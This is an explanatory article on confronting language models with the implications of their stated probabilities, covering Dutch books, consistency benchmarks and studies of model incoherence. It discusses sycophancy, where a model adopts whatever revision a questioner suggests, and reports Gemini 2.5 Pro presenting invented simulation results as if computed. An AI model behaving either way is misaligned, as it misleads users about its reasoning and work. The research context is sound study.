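# Confronting an AI system with the implications of its own stated beliefs

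## What does it mean to confront a model with what its beliefs imply?

Implication feedback means telling a forecaster what their stated probabilities imply and inviting them to revise those probabilities. The forecaster may be a person or a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A forecaster who states several related probabilities is also committed to others that nobody asked about. Someone who gives a factory a 30% chance of opening by 2028 is committed to a 70% chance that it will not open by then. If the same forecaster, asked separately, gives a 60% chance that it will not open by then, the two answers are inconsistent, and a questioner can point this out.

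The forecaster may then reconsider and give consistent numbers, or may simply give whatever number the questioner seems to want. Language models often give probabilities that break the rules of probability, so there are many opportunities to confront them this way. They also often give in to users who disagree with them, so there is some reason to worry that they will defer to the questioner rather than reconsider. Few experiments have run the full procedure on models. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who are shown what their own judgments imply, and of models given related but different tests.

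### The procedure

A questioner who wants to confront a model with the implications of its answers goes through five steps:

1. Ask the model for the probabilities of several logically related events. Researchers call this elicitation.
2. Work out what those probabilities imply about one another.
3. Show the model the implied numbers next to the numbers it stated.
4. Invite the model to revise any of its answers, or to leave them alone.
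5. Measure which numbers moved, how far they moved, and whether the new set breaks fewer rules than the old one.

How the questions are asked can affect whether a model's answers agree. If the model answers several related questions in one query (joint elicitation), it can make the answers fit as it goes. It ordinarily can't do this across separate conversations, because it starts each one with no memory of the others. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ask models most of their questions about stock returns one per session, to mimic questions from users with no shared context. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) also recommends keeping the model in one role throughout, such as weather forecaster, because it is not clear that answers from different roles should agree.

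Implication feedback differs from repair in that it invites the forecaster to revise. In repair, a program replaces incoherent probabilities with nearby coherent ones without consulting the forecaster. Repair always produces coherent probabilities, but the forecaster's probabilities may still be incoherent after implication feedback.

To measure the effect of confronting a model, an experimenter has to compare the change in its answers with the change that occurs when the model is merely asked the same questions twice. A language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so it can report a confidence of 0.30 on one run and 0.35 on the next. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that any single confidence report is one of several the model could have given.

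### Coherence and Dutch books

Coherence means that a set of stated probabilities obeys the rules of probability. No probability may fall below 0 or exceed 1, a certain event has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that an event and its complement, the event that it does not happen, must have probabilities that sum to 1. A further rule covers conditional probabilities:

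P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Dividing a forecaster's stated P(A and B) by its stated P(A) gives the implied conditional, the probability of B given A that follows from those two answers.

The best-known argument for obeying these rules is based on betting. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.30 should be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the forecaster's own prices that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and credits the statistician Bruno de Finetti with introducing the word "coherent" for probabilities that don't allow a Dutch book. In the simplest case, also described there, a person gives a probability of 0.51 both to a statement and to its denial. That person will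 pay $1.02 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1.

De Finetti's theorem states that somebody can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities if and only if those probabilities break the rules of probability. Andrews explains why this suits testing AI models. A search over all possible bets covers everything the rules require of those probabilities, so a set that passes cannot fail any other coherence test on the same probabilities. The search also doesn't require knowing what actually happened. The largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked measures how incoherent the set is.

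Philosophers have long disputed whether the threat of a sure loss gives anyone a reason to be coherent. A person can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who placed the same bets the wrong way round would give the incoherent person a sure gain. The threat has even less force for a language model, which has no money. A questioner can still use a Dutch book to detect errors, because where one exists, the stated probabilities cannot all be right. But this test doesn't measure how well the probabilities match the world. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150% is perfectly coherent.

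### A worked example

Suppose a user puts four questions about a planned factory to a model, in four separate conversations, and gets these (invented) answers:

- The factory opens by 2028: 0.30
- It does not open by 2028: 0.60
- It employs over 1,000 people, given that it opens: 0.80
- It opens and employs over 1,000 people: 0.15

The first two answers sum to 0.90. A bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 on each from the model, for 90 cents in total, and one of the two would have to pay out, guaranteeing a profit of 10 cents. The two tickets put $2 at stake, so the profit is 5 cents per dollar. Raising each answer by the same amount to make them coherent also requires a change of 0.05, to 0.35 and 0.65. Andrews and Sarkar show that the best guaranteed profit per dollar at stake always equals the largest change to any one answer, when the changes needed for coherence are spread to make that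 largest change as small as possible.

The other clash involves three answers. If the factory has a 0.30 chance of opening and a 0.15 chance of opening with over 1,000 staff, the chance of over 1,000 staff given that it opens should be 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50, but the model's answer was 0.80. Here too a bettor can profit, with three bets. First, the bettor sells the model, for 80 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the factory opens with over 1,000 staff and refunds the 80 cents if it never opens. Second, the bettor buys from the model, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the factory opens with over 1,000 staff. Third, the bettor sells the model, for 24 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if the factory opens. The bettor takes in 89 cents overall and owes a net 80 cents in every outcome. The 9-cent profit is the gap between 0.24, which is 0.30 × 0.80, and the model's answer of 0.15.

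Changing any one of the three numbers removes the clash:

| What changes | Opens | Over 1,000, given that it opens | Opens with over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as stated) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Joint probability rises | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Conditional falls | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Chance of opening falls | 0.1875 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The forecaster could also make smaller changes to two or three of the answers. Logic requires changing at least one answer but doesn't determine which. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about beliefs in general, that a demand for coherence need not come with a method for reaching it. The forecaster has to choose on other grounds, such as which answer has the best evidence behind it. If the company has published its staffing plans, the forecaster should probably keep the 0.80.

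This freedom lets the questioner steer the model's forecast. Someone who wants the factory to look small can tell the model that its answers imply a conditional probability of 0.50 rather than 0.80. Someone who hopes for a large employer can tell it that they imply a joint probability of 0.24 rather than 0.15, and someone who doubts that the factory will ever open can tell it that they imply a chance of opening below 19%. All three messages are true and report the same inconsistency. A model that adopted whichever number it was given would become consistent each time, but its forecast would depend on which message it received.

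The order of corrections also matters. If the model first fixes the clash between complements by raising the chance of opening from 0.30 to 0.40, the implied conditional falls from 0.50 to 0.375, further from the 0.80 it stated. If it instead first matches the stated conditional by lowering the chance of opening to 0.1875, the complement has to rise from 0.60 to 0.8125. A questioner who shows one clash at a time can therefore also steer the model through the order they choose, quite possibly without meaning to.

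### Implications that rest on an assumption

The factory clashes follow from the rules of probability alone, but many other implications that a questioner might put to a model require a further assumption. Suppose the model gives the factory a median cost of $40 million, meaning an even chance of costing more or less, and a 90th percentile of $60 million, meaning a one in ten chance of costing more than that. These two values imply only that the chance of a cost above $80 million is somewhere between zero and one in ten. To get a single figure, the questioner has to choose a curve and fit it to the two values.

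In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median. One standard deviation is then $15.6 million, so $80 million lies 2.56 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 193. In a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the cost follows the bell curve, $80 million is only 2.19 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, and the chance is about 1 in 70. The chance of exceeding $80 million therefore differs almost threefold between the two curves, although both fit all of the model's stated estimates.

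One reason to prefer the lognormal curve here is that the normal curve gives the same 1 in 193 chance to a cost below zero. But that reason rests on a fact about building costs, and a model can reject both curves without breaking any rule of probability. If the model had separately put the chance of exceeding $80 million at 1 in 20, its three answers would be coherent, even though a questioner using a normal curve would report a nearly tenfold discrepancy.

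A model told that its probabilities for an event and its complement sum to 0.90 can fix the inconsistency only by changing at least one of them. But the 1 in 193 figure depends on the curve the questioner assumed, so the model can reasonably reply that the curve is wrong. If it lowers its estimate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 193 without comment, it has adopted the questioner's assumption, perhaps without ever having seen it.

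### Two explanations of a revision

Suppose a model lowers its conditional probability from 0.80 to 0.50 after a user tells it that its other answers imply 0.50. It may have been seeking coherence, in which case it noticed the conflict, compared the grounds for the three answers and changed the weakest. Or it may have been seeking agreement and used the message only as a clue to the number the user had in mind. Researchers call this second tendency sycophancy, which means moving towards what a user appears to believe or want by more than the evidence the user has given justifies.

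That definition fits implication feedback a little awkwardly. A user who points out a clash between answers has offered no evidence about factories. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the message, because its answers would never have clashed. A real forecaster has reason to revise something, since at least one answer must be wrong, but the clash does not justify any particular revision. The forecaster can therefore be right to change an answer while merely deferring to the user in choosing which one to change.

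The revised numbers don't show whether the model was making its forecasts coherent or agreeing with the user, because agreeing also produces coherent forecasts when the user's arithmetic is right. Other cases should help distinguish the two. A model that tends toward coherence should give roughly the same forecast whichever of the true messages about the factory it receives, and it should keep its forecast when a user gets the division wrong. If it tends toward agreement, its forecast should follow the message each time. Both tendencies can operate in the same model, or in the same reply.

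### Whether stated probabilities are beliefs

Saying that a model revises its beliefs assumes that it has some. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have credences, or degrees of belief, and whether the demand for coherence applies to any they have.

The doubt about coherence starts from how language models are trained. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection from the internet and other sources. That collection contradicts itself, so a model meant to imitate it may have no reason to be coherent. People, by contrast, learn from a world without contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, who fall short of a standard, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which no such standard applies. On their account, a model that has had only pre-training is arational, so its 0.30 and 0.60 would not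 be a failing.

Hofweber and colleagues think later training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire the function of being true, and whatever aims at truth has reason to be coherent. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that comes closer to the truth however things turn out. In the factory example, the coherent pair 0.35 and 0.65 has a Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1) that is 0.0025 lower, and so better, than that of the pair 0.30 and 0.60, whether or not the factory opens. Hofweber and colleagues concede, however, that human raters reward answers that seem true to them. And when such a model contradicts itself, an observer cannot easily tell whether it failed to be coherent or succeeded in imitating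 incoherent text.

Hofweber and colleagues propose calculating a model's credence in a claim p from its probabilities for its next words. The model is asked whether p is the case, and its credence is the probability of an affirmative reply divided by the combined probability of affirmative and negative replies. If "yes" has probability 0.24, "no" has 0.56 and evasions have the remaining 0.20, the credence is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30. A model can have incoherent credences under this definition, because its credences in p and in the denial of p need not sum to 1.

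Keeling and Street are less sure that there is anything to measure. They consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. They also think the usual methods might miss credences even if they exist. For example, if you ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, the results depend on temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more or less varied. A belief ought not to depend on that setting. They think using the temperature from training avoids this problem, but they find no good account of why the spread of answers should reveal credences at all.

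Economists measure people's beliefs by offering real bets or paying for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that a model cannot collect the money and might not care about it. They propose looking inside the model for a state that meets four standards: accuracy on matters the model should know, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the state guides what the model does. They add that coherence alone proves little, because an internal state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also pass for coherent.

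Experiments can test whether a model uses a stated belief in its decisions, without examining the model's internals. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described patients to OpenAI's GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, about the same patient, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should reflect everything relevant that the model knows. An observer who knows the probability should then learn nothing more from the decision about whether the patient has the condition. As the probability rises, the model's choices should also shift towards actions that make more sense for a patient who has the condition. Yamin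 and colleagues prove that these two requirements are all that an outsider can test without making assumptions about the model's preferences.

The stated probabilities failed the first condition in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, because the models' decisions carried information about the patients that the probabilities left out. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6% for the other models, though for two of those the average reduction was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On the second condition, choices clearly shifted the right way in nine combinations and clearly broke the pattern in only one. Even meeting both conditions would show only that the model behaves like some reasoner who holds the stated belief, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could meet them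 too.

Yamin and colleagues also tested an implication that a questioner might put back to a model. The probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities under each possible value of some further fact, weighted by how likely each value is. The models typically broke this rule by far more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. This is a problem for implication feedback, which could make a model's stated numbers coherent without making them a better guide to what the model will do.

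Newer models act more as if they have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasting social science experiments. They tested whether one hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. It could for highly capable models, with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every pair of answers is in the right order. For the best models, the probability the model stated supplied over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were less predictable and often chose differently when the same decision was framed as a bet.

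A mismatch between what a model says and what it chooses does not always come from faulty beliefs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a follow-up by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences when users specify others. There is also the question of whether models have beliefs at all. Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its behaviour well enough. On this view, the strongest models would have beliefs of a sort. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

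In the same study, two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reasoned about each case five separate times and were asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. So the belief depends partly on the conversation and only partly on the model. When a model revises its numbers after seeing what they imply, its parameters don't change, and a user who asks about the factory in a new conversation may well get 0.30 and 0.60 again.

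## How incoherent are the probabilities that language models state?

When researchers asked language models from 2023 and 2024 related questions in separate conversations, the answers often broke the rules of probability, on some tests more than half the time. The best models of late 2026 come within about two percentage points of coherence on problems where the prompt contains all the evidence. Their coherence on open questions about the future is less clear, because the studies of older and newer models used different tests.

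### Identities that should equal zero

One way to measure incoherence is to combine several answers into a sum that must equal zero if they are coherent. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

because P(A) + P(B) counts the cases where both happen twice, and P(A or B) counts them once. Psychologists first used such identities to study people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied them to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and a large and a small version of Meta's LLaMA 2. They wrote 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025 (rainy and cold, for example), and half concerned politics and society, such as whether Britain and Greece would have left the EU. They asked for one probability at a time and then did the sums.

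People's answers miss zero in a regular way, which depends on how many terms have a plus sign and how many have a minus sign. The identity above has two of each, and people's answers to it average close to zero. Another identity has one more plus than minus:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Here people's combined answers are above zero on average, and the error roughly doubles when there are two more added terms than subtracted ones. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger model in each family made smaller errors than the smaller one, but none of the four was fully coherent.

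Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler. On this account, a person judges a probability by imagining N cases and counting how many contain the event. Because a small sample is a weak guide, the person then pulls the result towards 50%. If the underlying probability is θ and the strength of the pull is β, the average answer is

(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

The underlying probabilities cancel in the second identity, leaving an error of β / (N + 2β). With N = 10 imagined cases and β = 1, the error is 1/12, or about 0.08. It is twice as large for an identity with two more plus signs than minus signs.

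The same formula shows why checking that an event and its complement sum to 1 can miss this bias. If the pull raises the answer for an event, it lowers the answer for the complement by the same amount, so the two still sum to 1 on average. But if three events cover every possibility without overlapping, the answers sum to 13/12, or about 1.08. People's probabilities follow roughly the same pattern. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites findings that their probabilities for a hypothesis and its complement sum to about 1, while those for three or more exhaustive hypotheses sum to more.

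The pattern is weak evidence for the Bayesian Sampler, though. A forecaster who answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern, and a rival theory, in which random errors corrupt the count, also predicts it. Zhu and Griffiths accept that the models' answers don't distinguish the two theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler partly because other researchers have argued that predicting the next word amounts to a form of Bayesian inference.

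### Ten checks on forecasts

Averages can also hide errors that point in opposite directions. A model that gives 0.4 to both an event and its complement, and 0.6 to both in the next pair, is coherent on average but incoherent on each pair. Consistency checks avoid this problem by examining each set of answers separately. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for models whose answers nobody can yet grade. The checker uses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and looks for cases where the model's answers violate that relation. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were very inconsistent forecasters. For example, they sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible.

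*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of ten checks. The researchers took some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as the negation of one question or the combination of two. Combining questions at random would produce odd pairings, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation, for instance because the detailed terms of a "negation" didn't match those of the original question. The forecaster being tested then answered each question separately.

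To put all ten checks on one scale, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much a bettor could be sure of winning from the forecaster. Their bets differ from the simple tickets in the factory example. A bettor who moves the price of an event from f to p earns log(p / f) if the event happens and log((1 − p) / (1 − f)) if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster gives f to an event and g to its complement, and the bettor moves these prices to p and 1 − p. The total profit is then

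- log(p² / (f(1 − g))) if the event happens
- log((1 − p)² / ((1 − f)g)) if it doesn't

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives the size of the violation:

−2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

The formula gives about 0.01 for answers of 0.5 and 0.6, and Paleka and colleagues chose that score as the threshold for failing a check. The factory answers of 0.30 and 0.60 score 0.011 and narrowly fail. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.90, but they score 0.057 because the logarithm penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 1. A forecaster who says 1% when the chance is 5% offers odds about five times too long, whereas one who says 50% when the chance is 54% is only slightly off.

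The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check. OpenAI released this reasoning model in September 2024, so it is now several generations old.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Failed, forecasting-site questions | Failed, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 18% |
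| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% |
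| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

The model did best on the consequence and "and" checks, which require only that an answer fall within a range. The paraphrase check involves no logic beyond recognising the same question in different words, yet o1-mini failed it almost as often as the negation check. A model whose answers vary that much between two wordings of one question would fail the negation check about as often even if it handled the word "not" perfectly.

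### Updating on evidence

Coherence also limits how a forecast may change as evidence arrives. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio (the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other). A model that states all three quantities can therefore contradict itself about how much the evidence should change its forecast.

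Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had only been through pre-training. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". They used the model's next-word probabilities to calculate the odds between the two writers before and after the evidence, and how likely the evidence was given each writer. Each of these came from a separate copy of the model. Under Bayes' theorem, the change in the logarithm of the odds should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 cases.

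The coefficient rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with almost 15 billion parameters. But a correlation doesn't measure whether updates are the right size, so a model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would still score 1. Every model updated too little. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 moved its log odds about 46% as far as it should have, so evidence that ought to triple the odds would raise them by only around 65%. Imran and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect it has to do with the evidence phrases being much less likely than the names. Their largest model is small by current standards, and next-word probabilities may differ from the ones a model would state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has since extended the coefficient to beliefs that models put into words.

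Models that reason before answering update their probabilities far better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins and told each model how the proteins' properties were distributed. The model then saw the results of experiments on an unknown protein and stated the probability of each candidate. In one example with four equally likely candidates, a single measurement should have raised the leading candidate's probability to 0.967. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 with reasoning switched off and 0.967 with it on.

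A harder version of the task had no exact formula, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method it needed. It couldn't run a simulation, so it described the procedure and reported invented results, including a probability of 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. Once it could run Python code, it gave 0.266 for the same protein.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions to test models against their own judgments. They asked a model how likely each animal was to get a "yes" to each question, used Bayes' theorem to calculate what those estimates implied about the hidden animal, and compared the result with the model's overall probabilities. Without reasoning, the two diverged after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

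### How far incoherence has fallen

A model that updates well on numbers it is given can still make incoherent forecasts of real events. Filbry and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios based on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of open forecasting questions, and asked models about the parts of each scenario in separate chats. Ten scenarios tested the rule for one event described in two ways, ten tested the rule for nested events, such as a share price falling below $150 and below $140, and ten tested the rule for complements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B gave contradictory probabilities in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule.

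Some of the contradictions were large. Gemini, at a low reasoning setting, gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September and an 88% chance that it would not. The Taiwan pair scores almost eight times the threshold for failure under Paleka and colleagues' formula.

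But the overall rate probably overstates the problem. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation, so answers of 0.50 and 0.51 for complementary events fail, whereas Paleka and colleagues would pass them. Some of the pairs also lack the intended logical relation. In one pair, the first question is whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and the second is whether he will still hold the post on January 1. If Musk resigns, neither happens, so a coherent forecaster could give answers that sum to less than 1. Another pair relies on courts "blocking" postal-ballot restrictions being the same event as "striking them down", but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

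For the newest models, the best evidence comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested seven of them in October 2026. Each problem supplied some records and left one relevant fact for the model to infer. In one, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. Separate calls asked for the chance that the plant closes, the chance that one source, the Gazette, is careful, the chance that it is careless, and the chance that the plant closes in each of those two cases. The right answers fit together like this:

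0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The Gazette has a 0.258 chance of being careful and a 0.742 chance of being careless. The chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful, 0.374 if it is careless, and 0.307 overall. Potash measured, in log-odds, the gap between each model's direct answer and the answer implied by all its other answers to the same problem. Near even odds, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

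Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the gap scatters around zero as the wording changes, the model is unstable, but if it stays on one side of zero, the model's judgments really conflict. The persistent part in the table estimates the gap due to conflicting judgments. It can exceed the average gap because it comes from a subset of the questions and gives extra weight to large errors.

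| Model | Average gap | Persistent part (95% interval) | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
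| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

On the ordinary probability scale, GPT-6.1 Sol was off by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9, and half of their gaps were about 0.5 points or less. All seven models also almost always passed simpler checks. For example, their probabilities for the possible values of the hidden fact typically summed to within 0.02 of 1.

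Comparing these figures with o1-mini's doesn't show that incoherence has almost disappeared, because Potash's problems supply the evidence, and some also supply every number. On the simpler kinds of pure calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. When the problem described the sources only in words ("usually", "almost always") and asked about a claim with several linked parts, the gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Near even odds, a gap of 0.80 is about 19 percentage points. So incoherence grew when models had to supply more of the estimates themselves, and a forecast about Taiwan requires them to supply nearly all the estimates.

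Newer models are not always more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar compared fifteen models on stock returns, measuring the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in each model's probabilities. This profit varied about a hundredfold between models. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025 that is older than several of the others.

### Noise, wording and separate conversations

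Models choose their words partly at random, which explains only some of their incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths found slightly more incoherence at a temperature of 1 than at 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, but the models were still incoherent at 0. Randomness explains even less of the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer all five times to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions. Averaging its repeated answers made them only modestly more coherent.

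In Potash's test, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from instability, which averaging would reduce, while much of Gemini's persisted. Potash asked each wording only once, so the variation between wordings also includes ordinary randomness. An unstable model's contradiction may therefore disappear just because someone asks again.

Wording and irrelevant context can make answers conflict even when nothing is random. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the user to their prompts, and most of the notes increased incoherence. In some, the user mentioned having had coffee or said that their phone battery was at 70%. One of the largest increases came from a note in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A note that appears in every prompt could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards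 the same number. Suppose it pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. Coherent answers of 0.30 for an event and 0.70 for its complement then become 0.34 and 0.70, which sum to 1.04. Only a pull towards 0.50 would leave the sum unchanged.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that models updated in a nearly Bayesian way, but that the order of the questions substantially changed the probabilities they reported. A negated question necessarily uses different words, so a failed complement check may partly reflect the wording. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) addresses this with a control that doesn't reverse the claim or change any numbers in the prompt.

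Filbry and colleagues attribute the incoherence mainly to asking questions in separate conversations. When they asked the same questions within one chat, Gemini's failures fell to 10% of scenarios and Gemma's to one scenario in 30. They infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of estimates across chats. That fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's stated probabilities depend partly on the reasoning it writes. But a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.35 can find the probability of the opposite outcome by subtracting from 1, so coherence within a chat doesn't show that the model has reconsidered anything.

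Separate conversations can't be the whole explanation, because the models Potash tested also answered every question in a separate conversation, and the best of them were nearly coherent. If a model works out each answer correctly from the same records, the answers agree without any shared memory. Longer reasoning didn't seem to explain the differences in coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900. When a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

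The models in Potash's test also didn't share a common bias. When asked directly for the probability of a claim with several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give higher answers than their other answers implied, and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give lower ones. Zhu and Griffiths had suggested that the human-like pattern they saw in all four of their models was inherent in models trained to predict the next word. Potash's results suggest instead that the bias depends on how developers train each model, although the two studies tested different rules.

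A model may also represent probabilities more coherently than it states them. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Google's small Gemma 2 9B about dice rolls. On held-out questions, the sum of its stated probabilities for an event and its complement differed from 1 by 0.14 on average. They then trained a second network on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each question inside it, to extract a single quantity that changes sign when a question changes to its complement. Probabilities calculated from that quantity reduced the average difference to 0.04 on the same questions, but matched the true odds no better than the stated answers did. Zhu and colleagues built the rule for complements into the training, so the result shows that researchers can extract more coherent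 numbers from the model, but not whether the model uses them.

Incoherence can also arise without language or randomness. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, with its random elements turned off. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions the engine's evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Any system that estimates each case separately and only approximately can contradict itself in this way. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced its failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. In a version with somewhat less search than that, an algorithm designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A questioner who looks for a language model's contradictions may likewise find many more than its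 average failure rate suggests.

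## What happens when people are shown what their probabilities imply?

Statisticians who collect probabilities from human experts often show them what their answers imply and let them change those answers. Some experts correct a judgment or reject the calculation behind the implied number, while others approve everything they see. Many guidelines recommend the practice, but there is little evidence that it makes people's probabilities more accurate. Some of the coherence in the resulting probabilities comes from the analyst's software, whether or not the expert has reconsidered anything.

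### One person, several prior distributions

The practice has its roots in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value of an unknown quantity before new data arrive. Where earlier data are scarce, the analyst has to get the prior from somebody's judgment. In *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis* (1967), the statistician Robert Winkler had the same people state priors by four techniques. If the unknown quantity were the share of a shop's customers who pay late, the four requests would be roughly these:

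- **Cumulative probabilities:** name a share that the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, then name other shares that it has a given chance of exceeding.
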